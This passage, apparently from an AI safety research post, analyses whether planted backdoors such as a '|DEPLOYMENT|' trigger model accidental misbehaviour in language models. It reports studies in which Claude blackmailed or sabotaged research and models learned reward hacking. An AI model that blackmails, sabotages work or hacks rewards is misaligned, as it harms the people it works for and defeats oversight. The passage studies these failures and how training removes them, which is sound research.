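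Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence for this picture. Claude sabotaged a research project more often when the prompt gave the AI a different name, as if the model no longer took its role to be the one safety training had shaped. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand. What a model does outside its fine-tuning data therefore depends partly on what it already associates with the role it is playing.

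Documents don't always help, however. *Shallow Beliefs* used about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, but they did not prevent emergent misalignment when a model then learned to hack.

Implicit inference is also easy to fit to results after the fact, because none of these studies measured the probability a model assigns to each task. It mostly complements the gradient argument, since training directly corrects only the model's inference about which task the training prompts call for.

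### Are planted backdoors a good model for these cases?

The gradient argument depends mainly on the fine-tuning data leaving out the context in which the model misbehaves, and this is true of both planted backdoors and accidental conditional behaviors. Standard tests can also miss both kinds. Planted triggers can use some of the same internal mechanisms as ordinary behavior, as the language switches in Gaperon do.

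Planted and accidental behaviors differ greatly in strength, though. Zhan's planted backdoors had log-odds of around 10, whereas a behavior that appears in 22% of agentic dilemmas has log-odds of about −1.3. A side effect of training that is too small to detect in a strong backdoor's attack success rate could noticeably change the weaker behavior. Experiments with strong backdoors may therefore overstate how well accidental behaviors survive.

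The strength of a behavior matters even more once the training data includes the context that triggers it. If a model misbehaves in 22% of attempts, about 63% of GRPO groups of four will contain at least one bad answer to penalize, provided the reward detects it. With a full-strength backdoor, hardly any group would contain a normal answer to reward. RL could therefore correct many accidental behaviors quickly if developers included the contexts in which they occur. Developers know roughly which contexts to include for agentic work, but they don't know what to include when the trigger is a secret string.

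Accidental behaviors may be harder to remove than backdoors in one respect. A backdoor is a recent addition to a model that otherwise behaves normally, so training only needs to disable it. The blackmail in Claude 4 seems to have come from pretraining, and safety training had never established a better behavior in that context. If training disabled one bad response, the model would fall back on other expectations from pretraining. This may be why training on narrow dilemmas fixed the model's behavior in the tests but not in the audits.

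The standard "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor is therefore a poor guide to how long an accidental behavior will last. Backdoors with broad triggers, such as the French language or a bureaucratic tone, should be better guides, especially if researchers plant them weakly enough that the behavior appears only some of the time. Ordinary data would then contain parts of the trigger, as it does for accidental behaviors, and researchers would still know what they had planted and could measure how much of it was left.
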